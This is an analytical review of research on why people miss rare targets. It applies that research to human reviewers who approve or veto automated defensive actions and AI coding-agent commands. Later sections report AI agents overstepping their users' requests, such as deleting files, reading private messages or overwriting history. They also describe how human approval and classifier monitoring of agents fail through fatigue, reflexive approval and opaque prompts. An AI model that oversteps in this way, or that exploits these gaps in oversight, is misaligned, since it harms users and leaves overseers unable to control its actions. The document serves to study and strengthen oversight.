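A g of −1.80 is very large. If people's criteria follow a bell curve, the average person searching for rare targets was more conservative than about 96% of people searching for common ones. The miss rate does not follow from g alone, because it also depends on sensitivity, which is how well people can tell targets from harmless items. The change in sensitivity was small and not statistically significant.

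The size of the criterion effect varied widely between studies. Caruso and colleagues calculated that a new experiment should find an effect between −3.50 and −0.10, from very large to barely noticeable, so the direction is much easier to predict than the size.

Small studies also tended to report larger shifts than big ones. This is a common sign of publication bias, in which journals publish small studies mainly when the results are striking. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between tasks are a likelier cause, and they doubt that unpublished results could reverse the overall finding. They seem right about the direction of the shift, but the average of −1.80 could still be an overestimate of its size. They also could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

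Tasks with time limits did not produce reliably larger or smaller shifts than tasks without them. This analysis tested whether a deadline changes the effect of prevalence. A deadline could still raise misses equally at every level of prevalence, so the result does not show that a short veto window is safe. Laboratory tasks with strict deadlines also tend to have simpler displays.

Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis were between 2% and 5%, with few below 1%. Across that range, the shift grew roughly linearly, by 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. At that rate, lowering prevalence from 10% to 2% increases the shift by about 0.43, and lowering it from 2% to 0.1% adds only another 0.10. In the phone-game data described earlier, detection fell by a similar amount with every tenfold drop in frequency, which suggests a larger effect at very low prevalence.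 The two studies measured different things, and the meta-analysis has too little data at the low end to show which pattern would hold for a reviewer who sees one harmful action in 1,000.

### A criterion shift can include unseen targets

The meta-analysis found a change in criterion but not in sensitivity, which does not establish that people see rare targets and decide against them. Researchers calculate both measures from one answer per display, and that answer combines many decisions about separate items. A searcher who stops early can therefore appear to have a stricter criterion.

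In a hypothetical display of 20 items, a searcher inspects items in random order. The searcher recognises 95% of the targets they inspect and mistakes one in 200 of the harmless items they inspect for a target.

| | Hits | False alarms | Calculated c | Calculated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects all 20 items | 95% | 10% | −0.2 | 3.0 |
| Stops after 10 items | 50% | 5% | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The calculated criterion rises by a full unit even though the searcher judges each item as before. Calculated sensitivity also falls, whereas the meta-analysis found no average fall, which counts against early stopping as the only cause. Early stopping could still contribute a lot, because real searchers look at the most suspicious items first and so lose less by stopping early. Plain d′ can also appear to rise when people become more cautious, which could hide a fall caused by shorter searches.

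For this reason, the eye-tracking results are better evidence than the meta-analysis of whether people saw the targets they missed. Together, they suggest that rarity makes people both look less and require more evidence before reporting a target, and that in at least one well-measured task, most misses happened because people didn't look at the target.

### When rarity widens the category

Under some conditions, people respond to rarity by reporting more targets. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to sort items that varied gradually, such as dots ranging from purple to blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. They also widened their idea of what counted as a threatening face or an unethical research proposal when those became rare. Warning people about the tendency did not remove it.

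The participants did not find out whether their answers were right. Lyu and colleagues (2021) used similar sorting tasks with and without feedback. They found that people without feedback widened the category as its members became rarer, but people with feedback became more conservative about what they included, as in the low-prevalence effect.

Cox then compared visual search with and without feedback, asking people to look for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. The 106 participants who got feedback after every search missed more targets at 20% and gave up sooner when there was no target. The 98 who got no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or in how soon they gave up, but they raised more false alarms at 20%. These results come from a conference abstract, and targets at 20% prevalence are still far from rare.

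Searches with more realistic material have produced a milder version of this result. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments with road hazards and with cancerous blood cells in which rarity made people more conservative only when they received feedback. Without feedback, this bias disappeared, but people did not reliably develop the opposite bias. An experiment on matching unfamiliar faces also produced the low-prevalence effect only with feedback.

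The meta-analysis supports the same conclusion across many more tasks. The criterion shift was 0.97 larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial than in studies that gave none. The confidence interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86), so the difference could be trivial or as large as the average effect. The two groups of studies may also have differed in other ways. Summarizing performance after each block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six comparisons came from one publication.

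However, the effect can occur without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and their volunteers' miss rate still rose from 10% to 31% when the volunteers could not correct their answers. But the volunteers knew that tools would be rare, because the experimenters had warned them and an on-screen label before each set showed whether prevalence was high, medium or low. Becker and colleagues also gave no feedback and found a small effect.

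Expectation would explain most of this pattern. When people are confident that targets are rare, they become less willing to report one, and either an announcement or feedback can give them that confidence.

### What a reviewer would learn from vetoes

Participants in the experiments received feedback on every mistake or on none. A reviewer of automated defences would probably hear about some mistakes much more often than others, so what follows is an inference from the laboratory results.

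People are likely to notice a wrong veto quickly. If the reviewer stops the isolation of an infected computer, the computer keeps sending hostile traffic, the system raises further alerts, and a colleague asks why nobody cut it off. If the reviewer allows a harmful action, people may take much longer to notice. Isolating the payroll server would bring complaints within the hour, but revoking a rarely used recovery account might go unnoticed until somebody needs it. By then, few people would connect the problem with an action a reviewer allowed months earlier.

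Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. The reviewer stops five, lets five run and later learns of only one of those five. The reviewer therefore knows of six harmful actions, so they seem rarer than they are. The reviewer becomes more cautious about using the veto and stops only three of the next ten harmful actions. If the reviewer again learns of one in five misses, the known total falls to four or five. Harmful actions now seem even rarer, although their true rate has not changed. This could not happen in a laboratory with complete feedback, because the observer would hear about every miss.

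Complaints about wrong vetoes would push in the same direction. A reviewer who wrongly stops only 0.2% of correct actions would make about 20 wrong vetoes in those 10,000 actions, compared with five justified ones. Most feedback on vetoes would then be that the action should have gone ahead.

Complaints would correct a reviewer who vetoed too many actions, but nothing comparable would correct one who had become too reluctant to intervene. The reviewer might instead widen the category of harmful actions, because hearing nothing after letting an action run does not confirm that the action was correct. But the extra vetoes would be wrong, and the reviewer hears about those mistakes soonest, so each complaint would narrow the category again.

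Even without feedback, the reviewer can learn that harmful actions are rare. The organisation lets the system act without permission because it is usually right, and the reviewer almost certainly knows this. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers also knew the prevalence in advance and received no feedback, and they became more likely to miss tools as tools became rarer. Withholding feedback from a reviewer who already trusts the system would therefore probably help less than the experiments with uninformed volunteers suggest.

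## Whether trained professionals miss rare targets at work

Most experiments on rare targets use volunteers who have never done the job that the task imitates. A radiologist's years of practice, or the knowledge that a missed cancer may kill someone, could protect against the low-prevalence effect. This is hard to test because experiments with very rare targets need thousands of cases, and as Wolfe explains in his 2016 review, a radiologist who reads that many in a year can't read them in an afternoon. Records of ordinary work don't solve the problem, because researchers may never learn that a patient's cancer was missed.

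### The same mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, avoided this problem by mixing test cases into a hospital's normal screening work. They chose 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer. Some of these were older images on which a radiologist had missed a cancer visible in hindsight. The other 50 came from women who had shown no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards.

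Fourteen breast radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience agreed to take part. The researchers gave each test case a fictitious name and record and added the cases to the queue over nine months, which raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each test case went to only one radiologist, who learned it was a test only on trying to file a final report calling it abnormal. None of the radiologists reported noticing that a test case seemed out of place.

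Nine months after the clinical part ended, six of the same radiologists each read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. This time half of the cases contained cancer, and the radiologists knew they were in a study.

| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic, most of which were possible to see. All six laboratory readers found the same seven, including a 10-millimetre cluster of calcium specks in a 56-year-old woman. At least one of the six found each of the other eight, but that is weaker evidence, because a difficult cancer had six chances of being found.

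The two sessions differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is waiting. But a false alarm in the laboratory affected nobody, whereas in the clinic it brings a healthy woman back for more tests. The radiologists may have reported doubtful cases more freely in the laboratory for that reason, whatever the prevalence.

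The clinical figures also come from 14 people, with one person reading each case, while the laboratory figures come from six people who each read every case. When the researchers kept only the clinical readings by those six, which were 41% of all the clinical readings, they saw the same pattern, though with less statistical power.

The error rates in the table imply that the criterion, c, rose from about −0.3 in the laboratory to about 0.2 in the clinic, and that d′ fell from about 1.8 to about 1.4. With only 50 cancers, each read once in the clinic, chance could easily account for the fall in d′. If the fall was real, radiologists in the clinic were worse at telling cancer from normal tissue, as well as more reluctant to report it. Shorter searches could cause both changes.

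A cleaner experiment would raise the prevalence of cancer in the clinic itself, but radiologists who normally find it in three or four women per 1,000 would notice at once if one case in ten had it. Evans and colleagues suggest adding test cases at a later stage instead, when women return for a closer look and cancer is much more common.

Wolfe points out that the 30% miss rate falls within the usual estimate that radiologists miss 20–30% of cancers in breast screening. He suggests that rarity may cause perhaps half of these misses. His guess is reasonable but generous, because it attributes the whole difference between the clinic and the laboratory to rarity. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review from January 2026, lists many other causes, including stopping after the first finding, fixing on a first impression and the technical limits of the images.

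Wolfe describes a classic division, based on eye-tracking studies, of the cancers and other abnormalities that radiologists miss: those they never look at, those they look at for less than about half a second, and those they examine at length but do not report. Researchers have traditionally found the three groups to be roughly equal in size. If the same division held for rare targets, lowering the criterion could not prevent about a third of the misses, because the radiologist never looked at the abnormality.

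### Why prevalence left one measure of accuracy unchanged

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the mammography result. Evans and colleagues describe a 2003 laboratory study in which Gur and colleagues varied prevalence and found no change in the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC).

The AUC is the probability that an observer gives a randomly chosen case with disease a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. The AUC depends only on how well the observer ranks cases, so moving the cut-off between "report" and "don't report" doesn't change it.

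In the earlier example, the observer with a d′ of 2 missed 16% of targets when the cut-off was 1.0 and 90% when it was 3.3. The AUC was about 92% in both cases.

The two studies are compatible because Gur's team measured how well people ranked cases, whereas Evans and colleagues counted the cancers that radiologists failed to report. Gur's team reanalysed their data in 2008 and found that confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in criterion. The settings also differed, since Gur's observers worked in a laboratory at every prevalence level, while Evans and colleagues took their low-prevalence figures from a working clinic.

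A veto is a yes-or-no decision, so the miss rate matters more than the AUC. A security team could try to use the stable AUC by asking reviewers to rate how suspicious each action looks and having software stop every action rated above a fixed cut-off. But if reviewers give lower ratings when harmful actions are rare, a cut-off that worked in an exercise full of harmful actions would stop too few of them in normal work. The team would have to set the cut-off using ratings from normal work.

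### Newly trained airport screeners

In a 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 US airport security officers who had just finished their training. The officers searched for threats at a prevalence of 5% or less and again at 50%. The paper is subtitled "Trained observers miss rare targets, too", and Wolfe's review describes the effect as similar to the one in mammography.

The officers received feedback only when targets were common, so the two conditions differed in feedback as well as prevalence. It is unclear whether this widened or narrowed the gap in misses between them. Feedback on mostly harmless bags tends to make people less willing to report a threat, so withholding it may have reduced misses when targets were rare. But feedback in the 50% condition confirmed that threats were common, which may have made the officers more willing to report one and so widened the gap.

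The comparison is still useful because checkpoint screeners also look for rare targets and, as Wolfe notes, get partial feedback at best. It shows that training alone doesn't remove the effect. It can't show whether years of checkpoint work would, because these officers didn't yet have that experience. However, the radiologists in the mammography study had up to 30 years of experience and still missed more cancers in the clinic. Wolfe's review also mentions a similar effect among cytologists, who examine cells from cervical screening tests.

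In a meta-analysis, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far the criterion shifts, but they cite only three earlier studies of radiologists and security officers as grounds for expecting that result.

### Rare cancers that radiologists found

Radiologists don't always do worse on rare targets. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues asked ten radiologists and ten novices to look for three kinds of abnormality in 2,000 images of lungs. A bulla, an air pocket that usually has no medical importance on its own, appeared in 40% of the images. A ground-glass nodule, which can be an early cancer, appeared in 8%, and an obvious cancer in 2%. The remaining half showed healthy lungs. Each image appeared for at most a second.

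| | Bulla (40%) | Ground-glass nodule (8%) | Cancer (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by radiologists | 4.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Missed by novices | 6.7% | 8.7% | 11.5% |

The novices' miss rates rose as the abnormalities became rarer, but the differences were not statistically significant. The radiologists missed the common, harmless bullae most often, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. Nakashima and colleagues think that knowing which abnormalities are serious helped the radiologists find them.

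Other explanations are less encouraging. Radiologists often leave a single bulla out of their reports even when they notice it, so habit may explain some of the missed bullae. The task was also easy. The researchers made the bulla a black circle, the nodule a grey one and the cancer a white one, all clearly larger than the surrounding blood vessels, so that novices could recognise them. The radiologists' d′ was about 4.5, which leaves little overlap between targets and harmless images. Because the three abnormalities looked different, the experiment could not separate the effect of rarity from that of appearance.

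Even so, the experiment suggests that expertise can protect people from missing a rare target when it is easy to see and they already know it is serious. A reviewer might similarly stop every attempt to isolate a hospital's main patient database, even if the system rarely proposed it. But the reviewer could still miss an action whose harm was less obvious or that nobody had listed as serious. The radiologists in the mammography study had to find less obvious targets, because Evans and colleagues had chosen fairly subtle cancers.

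### Blood cells and road hazards

In the experiments with blood cells and road hazards described earlier, rarity made people more cautious only when they received feedback. Caruso and colleagues credit the road study to Song and Wolfe and the blood-cell study to Lyu and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues tested both experts and novices and found the same pattern in each group.

The blood-cell result shows that experts are not immune to the low-prevalence effect, since feedback on rare targets made them more cautious in the same way as novices. It also shows that the effect is not a fixed feature of expert work. If the effect disappeared whenever feedback was scarce, most professionals would be safe from it, because they seldom learn immediately whether they were right.

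The mammography study is hard to reconcile with that. Its radiologists were doing their normal work, in which they get only partial feedback, and they still missed 30% of the test cancers. They may not have needed feedback because years of screening had already taught them that cancer is rare. An expert doing a laboratory task has less reason to assume that cancer is as rare in the samples as in a clinic, and may depend on feedback to find out. The available studies also cannot rule out that part of the gap between the clinic and the laboratory had nothing to do with prevalence.

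A reviewer of automated actions, who already knows that the system is nearly always right, is closer to the radiologist in this respect.

### Covert tests at US checkpoints

Discussions of rare targets often mention a much higher miss rate than any of these. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports a 95% failure rate in a 2015 covert test by the US Department of Homeland Security, in which undercover officials tried to carry forbidden items through working checkpoints. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the same percentage as a miss rate for baggage screeners and suggests that rarity may cause such high rates.

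Live Science links the failures to a different weakness, which Mitroff and other psychologists call a subsequent search miss. After finding one forbidden item, people are more likely to overlook a second, partly because the first prompts them to look for similar things. In Mitroff's example, a radiologist in "tumor mode" will find another tumour but miss a broken bone.

Either explanation could be partly right, but a failure rate alone supports neither. For a checkpoint to stop a forbidden item, the item has to pass through equipment that can detect it and remain recognisable despite the tester's efforts to hide it. The screener then has to notice it, and a colleague has to search the right bag thoroughly enough to find it. An item under a tester's clothes never appears on the baggage X-ray. If the officer at the X-ray spots a suspicious shape but a colleague doesn't find the item in the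 bag, the checkpoint has failed the test even though the visual search succeeded.

A covert test also lacks the comparison with high prevalence that made the mammography study informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that screeners miss 95% of the hidden items in a covert test. If the items were so well hidden that screeners would have missed 90% of them even with one in every second bag, rarity could explain only five of the 95 percentage points. If screeners would have missed 30% at that higher prevalence, rarity could explain up to 65 points. The covert test alone can't distinguish between these cases.

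The prevalence is also uncertain, because checkpoint software can add images of fictional threats to scans of real bags, so screeners may see targets far more often than passengers carry them. The result is more than ten years old, so it is a poor guide to how US checkpoints perform today.

The same caution applies if a security team secretly tests its own veto by making the defence system propose a harmful action. If the action runs, the reviewer may have judged it harmless or been away, the screen may not have shown the fact that mattered, or the stop command may have arrived too late. The team would need a record of what the reviewer opened and when before it could blame the reviewer's attention.

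### How a harmful action differs from a tumour or a weapon

Like these professionals, reviewers with a veto work through long runs of harmless cases, hear about few of their misses and know that a miss can be far worse than a false alarm. The jobs differ in what the target is, how the evidence reaches the person and what information a machine has already provided.

A radiologist who screens for breast cancer knows what kind of thing to look for, but experts can be surprisingly poor at noticing anything else. Wolfe and two colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan and asked radiologists to search for small white lung nodules. Only four of the 24 radiologists reported the gorilla.

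Baggage screeners look for a wider range of targets than readers of medical images do, and have less guidance about where to look. McCarley (2004) notes that human anatomy is consistent enough for experienced readers to look first where an abnormality is likely, whereas objects in a bag can lie almost anywhere. A list of automated actions looks more orderly than a bag because each entry can show the computer, the alert and the proposed response in the same place, but whether an action is harmful often depends on facts the entry doesn't show. For example, isolating a payroll server may be right on an ordinary day but disastrous on payday, and the two entries could look almost identical.

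A mammogram also stays unchanged on the screen until the radiologist has finished with it, and 46% of the cases in Evans and colleagues' study came with an earlier mammogram for comparison. Someone reviewing an automated action may have to collect evidence from alerts, logs and a list of what each computer does, and the facts can change while the veto window is open. For example, a computer that was idle when the system proposed isolating it may start a critical job ten seconds later.

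Radiologists also have to decide every case, so their 30% miss rate doesn't include the misses that happen when a reviewer with a veto is away or busy.

The largest difference is the machine's part in the decision, although both professions use some automation. The mammograms in the 2013 study carried marks from computer-aided detection, software that highlights tissue that may be cancerous. A person still has to judge the highlighted areas and check whether the computer overlooked something, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Airport screeners can have automated help too. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied 112 professional screeners who worked with such a system.

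These aids draw attention to a possible target, which encourages the person to report one. A proposed automated defensive action has the opposite effect, because the system has already classified the computer as infected or the account as stolen, and the proposal implies that nothing is wrong with the action. To veto it, the reviewer has to decide that the system is wrong, whereas a radiologist who reports a cancer that the software didn't mark is adding to its findings.

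## Whether people approving automated actions miss the harmful one

A reviewer who vetoes an action has to disagree with a machine that is almost always right. Psychologists were studying how well people do this in aviation decades before AI systems needed human permission to run commands.

### Monitoring a reliable machine

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence of how automation complacency, or checking a reliable machine less, affects performance. Participants watched for failures in an automated system whose reliability was constant for some of them and varied for others.

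Among people who monitored automation while doing other tasks, those whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

A good defence system resembles the steady automation because it performs consistently well, which gives the reviewer little reason to check. The reviewer probably also has other work, such as investigating alerts and answering colleagues, which puts them in the position of the participants who missed failures. A reviewer with no other work is closer to the participants who caught them, although a harmful action with an ordinary-looking description may be harder to recognise than a failure in a system on display.

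Complacency is easy to confuse with the low-prevalence effect because a reliable machine can produce both, but the low-prevalence effect also occurs without a machine. Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers searched pictures of luggage with no automated help and no other task, and they still missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rare. Parasuraman and colleagues found a difference between steady and varying reliability, which is not the same as a difference between few failures and many.

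An experiment could separate complacency from the low-prevalence effect. Two groups of reviewers would see the same 1,000 actions, one of which is harmful. One group would believe that a machine with a spotless record proposed the actions, and the other that trainees did. If the group that trusts the machine misses the harmful action more often, the extra misses come from complacency, because harmful actions are equally rare for both groups. If both groups miss harmful actions at a higher rate than they would when 200 of the 1,000 are harmful, that increase is the low-prevalence effect.

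Outside an experiment, complacency and the low-prevalence effect appear together as the defence system improves, so nobody can tell from a log of missed actions which one caused the misses. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Relieving the reviewer of other duties should reduce complacency, but it might not reduce the low-prevalence effect, which occurred in the luggage volunteers even though they had no other duties.

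### Rare attacks in an inbox

Sawyer and Hancock directly tested the effect of rarity in a computer security task. Participants did simulated clerical work with emails that contained sensitive personal information. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% (3, 15 or 60 emails) were attacks.

Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at an attack rate of 1% than at the higher rates. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, as it did with item frequency in the phone game. These results are the evidence for the paper's argument that better automation weakens the human check.

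The experiment had only 33 participants, all students, and each worked at only one attack rate, according to *Phishing psychology* (2019), an article by Kaspersky, which sells security software. If the groups were equal in size, the 1% group had 11 people, who received 33 attacks in total. That is enough data to support the direction of the result, but three attack rates are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

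These attacks came from outside, whereas in the veto task a machine proposes the actions. Complacency may still have played a part. Kaspersky reports that the researchers suggested greater trust in the system's safety as one explanation.

Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, concluded that low phishing prevalence and a heavy email load can both influence how people classify emails. But in all of their experiments, participants performed near chance at telling phishing from genuine emails. They were nevertheless overconfident and rated the task as easy.

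When sensitivity is that low, asking people to be more suspicious mostly replaces misses with false alarms. If reviewers of automated actions were equally poor at recognising harm, their vetoes would be close to random, and making harmful actions more common would not fix that.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

The largest relevant experiment appears in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant, which writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands before running them. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier screens actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

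Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts.

Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Each tester therefore faced exactly one target and had no particular reason to expect it, since nobody had announced it.

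The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers stopped a dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

This is much closer to the veto task than a search for weapons or letters. A machine proposed a series of mostly acceptable actions, a person could stop each one, and one of them was harmful. The main difference is that Claude Code waited for an answer before acting, so the 13.6% doesn't include misses that happen because the person is away.

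### The commands that the classifier missed

The overall figures show how people perform alone, but an organisation with good automated screening needs to know how often a person would stop the harmful actions that the screening misses. Anthropic doesn't give this rate, though its counts are enough to calculate it.

The classifier missed 116 commands (1,053 − 937). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people stopped only six that the classifier allowed.

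| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. This is the closest published estimate of how often human reviewers catch what good automation misses. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

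The same people stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or about 15%. They were therefore roughly a third as likely to stop the commands that the classifier missed, and chance does not easily explain a gap that large. The most likely reason is that some dangerous commands are harder for both software and people to recognise.

If the classifier and the person had failed independently, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, but they stopped six. Adding a person to the classifier would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that were run to 10.4%, from 11.0%.

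The testers judged the prompts without knowing what a classifier would have done, and the 5% comes from comparing their answers with its results afterwards. Someone actually working as a backstop would know that software had already screened the actions, which could make complacency worse, and would see even fewer dangerous ones. But someone who saw only a few doubtful actions each day would have more time for each.

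Some of the classifier's errors are also ones an attentive person should be able to catch. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of a version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks for a "clean up" of proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to have their history overwritten. The user knows what they meant, so a careful user has information that the classifier lacks. Anthropic therefore wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The 2026 experiment gives reason to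 doubt that people often review carefully.

### How much of the result is due to rarity

Anthropic had no comparison group that saw dangerous commands often, so we can't tell how many of the misses would have disappeared if such commands had been common. The 13.6% therefore doesn't demonstrate the low-prevalence effect.

Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands they met early on, before a long run of harmless prompts could have influenced them much. After 50 or more prompts, they approved about 95%. Session length therefore accounts for at most 12 of those 95 percentage points, which suggests that much of the problem has other causes.

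Rarity could still have contributed to the early misses, because testers may have arrived expecting dangerous commands to be rare. Fatigue, haste or growing trust in Claude could also help explain the later decline, as could differences between people who reach 50 prompts and those who don't. Even so, the chance of stopping a dangerous command fell to less than a third of its early value, which is a warning for any reviewer who answers prompts all day.

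The result also doesn't include a false-alarm rate. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers rejected 3% of safe commands, which is only an assumption, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion, c, about 1.5. Both would be bad for a reviewer. Even with a neutral criterion, a reviewer with a d′ of 0.8 would miss about 35% of dangerous commands and reject about 35% of safe ones.

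Testers can have a low d′ even if they know enough to recognise the danger. Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous, but even a skilled tester cannot spot the danger in a prompt they approve without reading. If most testers did this, their calculated sensitivity would be low, as it is for a searcher who stops early.

The testers also had little reason to care. A dangerous command in a test environment could not delete their own work or expose an employer's data, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad would happen. Knowing they were under evaluation could have made them more careful, but they probably concentrated on the coding, which they thought the study was about. A reviewer employed to protect a hospital's network should do better, though how much better is unknown. Having real patients to think about did not prevent radiologists from missing 30% of test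 cancers at work.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study a week before making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, and used the study to argue for the change. The classifier's figure of 89% deserves more caution than the 13.6% for people, because the same ideas about danger may have shaped both the test commands and the classifier. That would favour the classifier even if nobody intended it. An independent team could test this with commands that Anthropic had never seen.

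Data from ordinary use also show that harmful actions get past people, but these data are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures do not give a miss rate, because an AI model graded the sessions, users had chosen their own mode, and actions that users stopped were not counted.

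The company also compares the 3% rejection rate for permission prompts with the 39% rate at which users reject Claude's plans, and takes this as evidence that people approve commands by reflex. The contrast is only suggestive. A plan can be harmless and still not be what the user wants, so users may reject it just to get a better one. Users may also be right to accept nearly every command if nearly every command is fine, so a high approval rate doesn't show whether they checked the commands.

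According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point avoided permission prompts by switching off the checks or telling Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Reviewers on a security team could similarly mute the notifications that open each veto window, and the team's records would still list a human reviewer for every action.

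### Approvals when a third of the actions are unwanted

A smaller study suggests that people do somewhat better when harmful actions are common but still approve many of them, so rarity may not be the main reason they approve such actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day.

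The assistant proposed 18 actions in areas like email, travel and money. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond anything the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Overreach made up 39% of the actions, far above the prevalence in any study of rare targets.

Yan assigned 34 of the participants to approve or deny every action. They approved 96 of the 238 overreach actions they saw (40%) and 94% of the required actions. Those figures imply a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7, so the participants could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well but leaned towards approval. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

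An action can overreach without being harmful. One of the seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome, and 88% of these participants approved it. Without the call, the approval rate for overreach falls to 32%. Only 21% approved the public post about travelling, which might attract burglars, but about 35% let the assistant read private messages, and the same share let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

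Some participants might have wanted these extra services. However, Yan also asked people beforehand how the assistant should handle some of the same actions. In another group, whose members could set rules in advance, participants had to decide 56 times during the simulated day on an action for which they had earlier answered "never". They approved it 24 times. Some may have changed their minds, but an action that looks reasonable in the middle of a task is also easier to approve than the same action in a questionnaire.

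People in that group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about. Participants in every group still reported a high sense of control. A reviewer's confidence in the veto is therefore poor evidence that it works, as participants' overconfidence in the phishing experiments also showed.

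For a third group, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions automatically and sent the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven overreach actions, so overreach made up 70% of the prompts. These participants still approved 46% of the overreach actions, slightly more than the people who had to decide on every action. The groups differed in other ways too, but the result doesn't suggest that concentrating unwanted actions in fewer prompts was enough to make people stop them.

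Yan's participants stopped 60% of overreach and Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, but this comparison can't show that prevalence caused the gap, because the studies differed in other ways. Yan used plain-language descriptions that named the data, recipient or amount involved, while the coding testers read technical commands in the middle of other work. The participants, the actions and the definition of a target also differed. Both studies were simulations in which nobody could lose money or data.

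In both studies, people approved a large share of unwanted actions even when conditions were favourable, as they were early in a session in Anthropic's study and when overreach was common in Yan's. A reviewer would therefore still miss many unwanted actions without the low-prevalence effect.

### Prompts that hide what an action does

People may also miss a harmful action because the approval prompt omits the fact that matters. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of AI assistants that damaged, deleted or leaked users' files, or could have done so. They found that the user's review of the assistant's actions contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports.

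In 80 of these reports, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports fall into both groups. Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals partly to fatigue, since a single session can otherwise produce hundreds of prompts.

The uninformative prompts showed the command that would run but not its effect on the user's files. In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to replace a single word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of code that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. It also included an option to turn off future requests for approval of that editing command, so a user who had struggled to judge one edit could approve many more with the same keystroke.

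Short commands can be just as opaque. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run. Zhong and colleagues also describe a build command that triggers malicious code in a package the project depends on. The code reads the user's private login key and changes their command-line settings, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes this from an ordinary build.

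If a dangerous command looks identical to a safe one, a reviewer who sees only the prompt cannot tell them apart, which in signal detection terms means a d′ of zero. Lowering the reviewer's criterion for a veto or making such commands more common would not help the reviewer distinguish them. The same problem arises when a veto prompt names a server but doesn't mention that it is running payroll.

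The reports can't show how often people miss harmful actions, because users rarely complain publicly about a command they stopped. They also overrepresent harm that somebody noticed, since unnoticed harm would mostly go unreported. In 83% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, the user had noticed the harm immediately, but because of this bias the figure is consistent with reviewers seldom learning about their misses.

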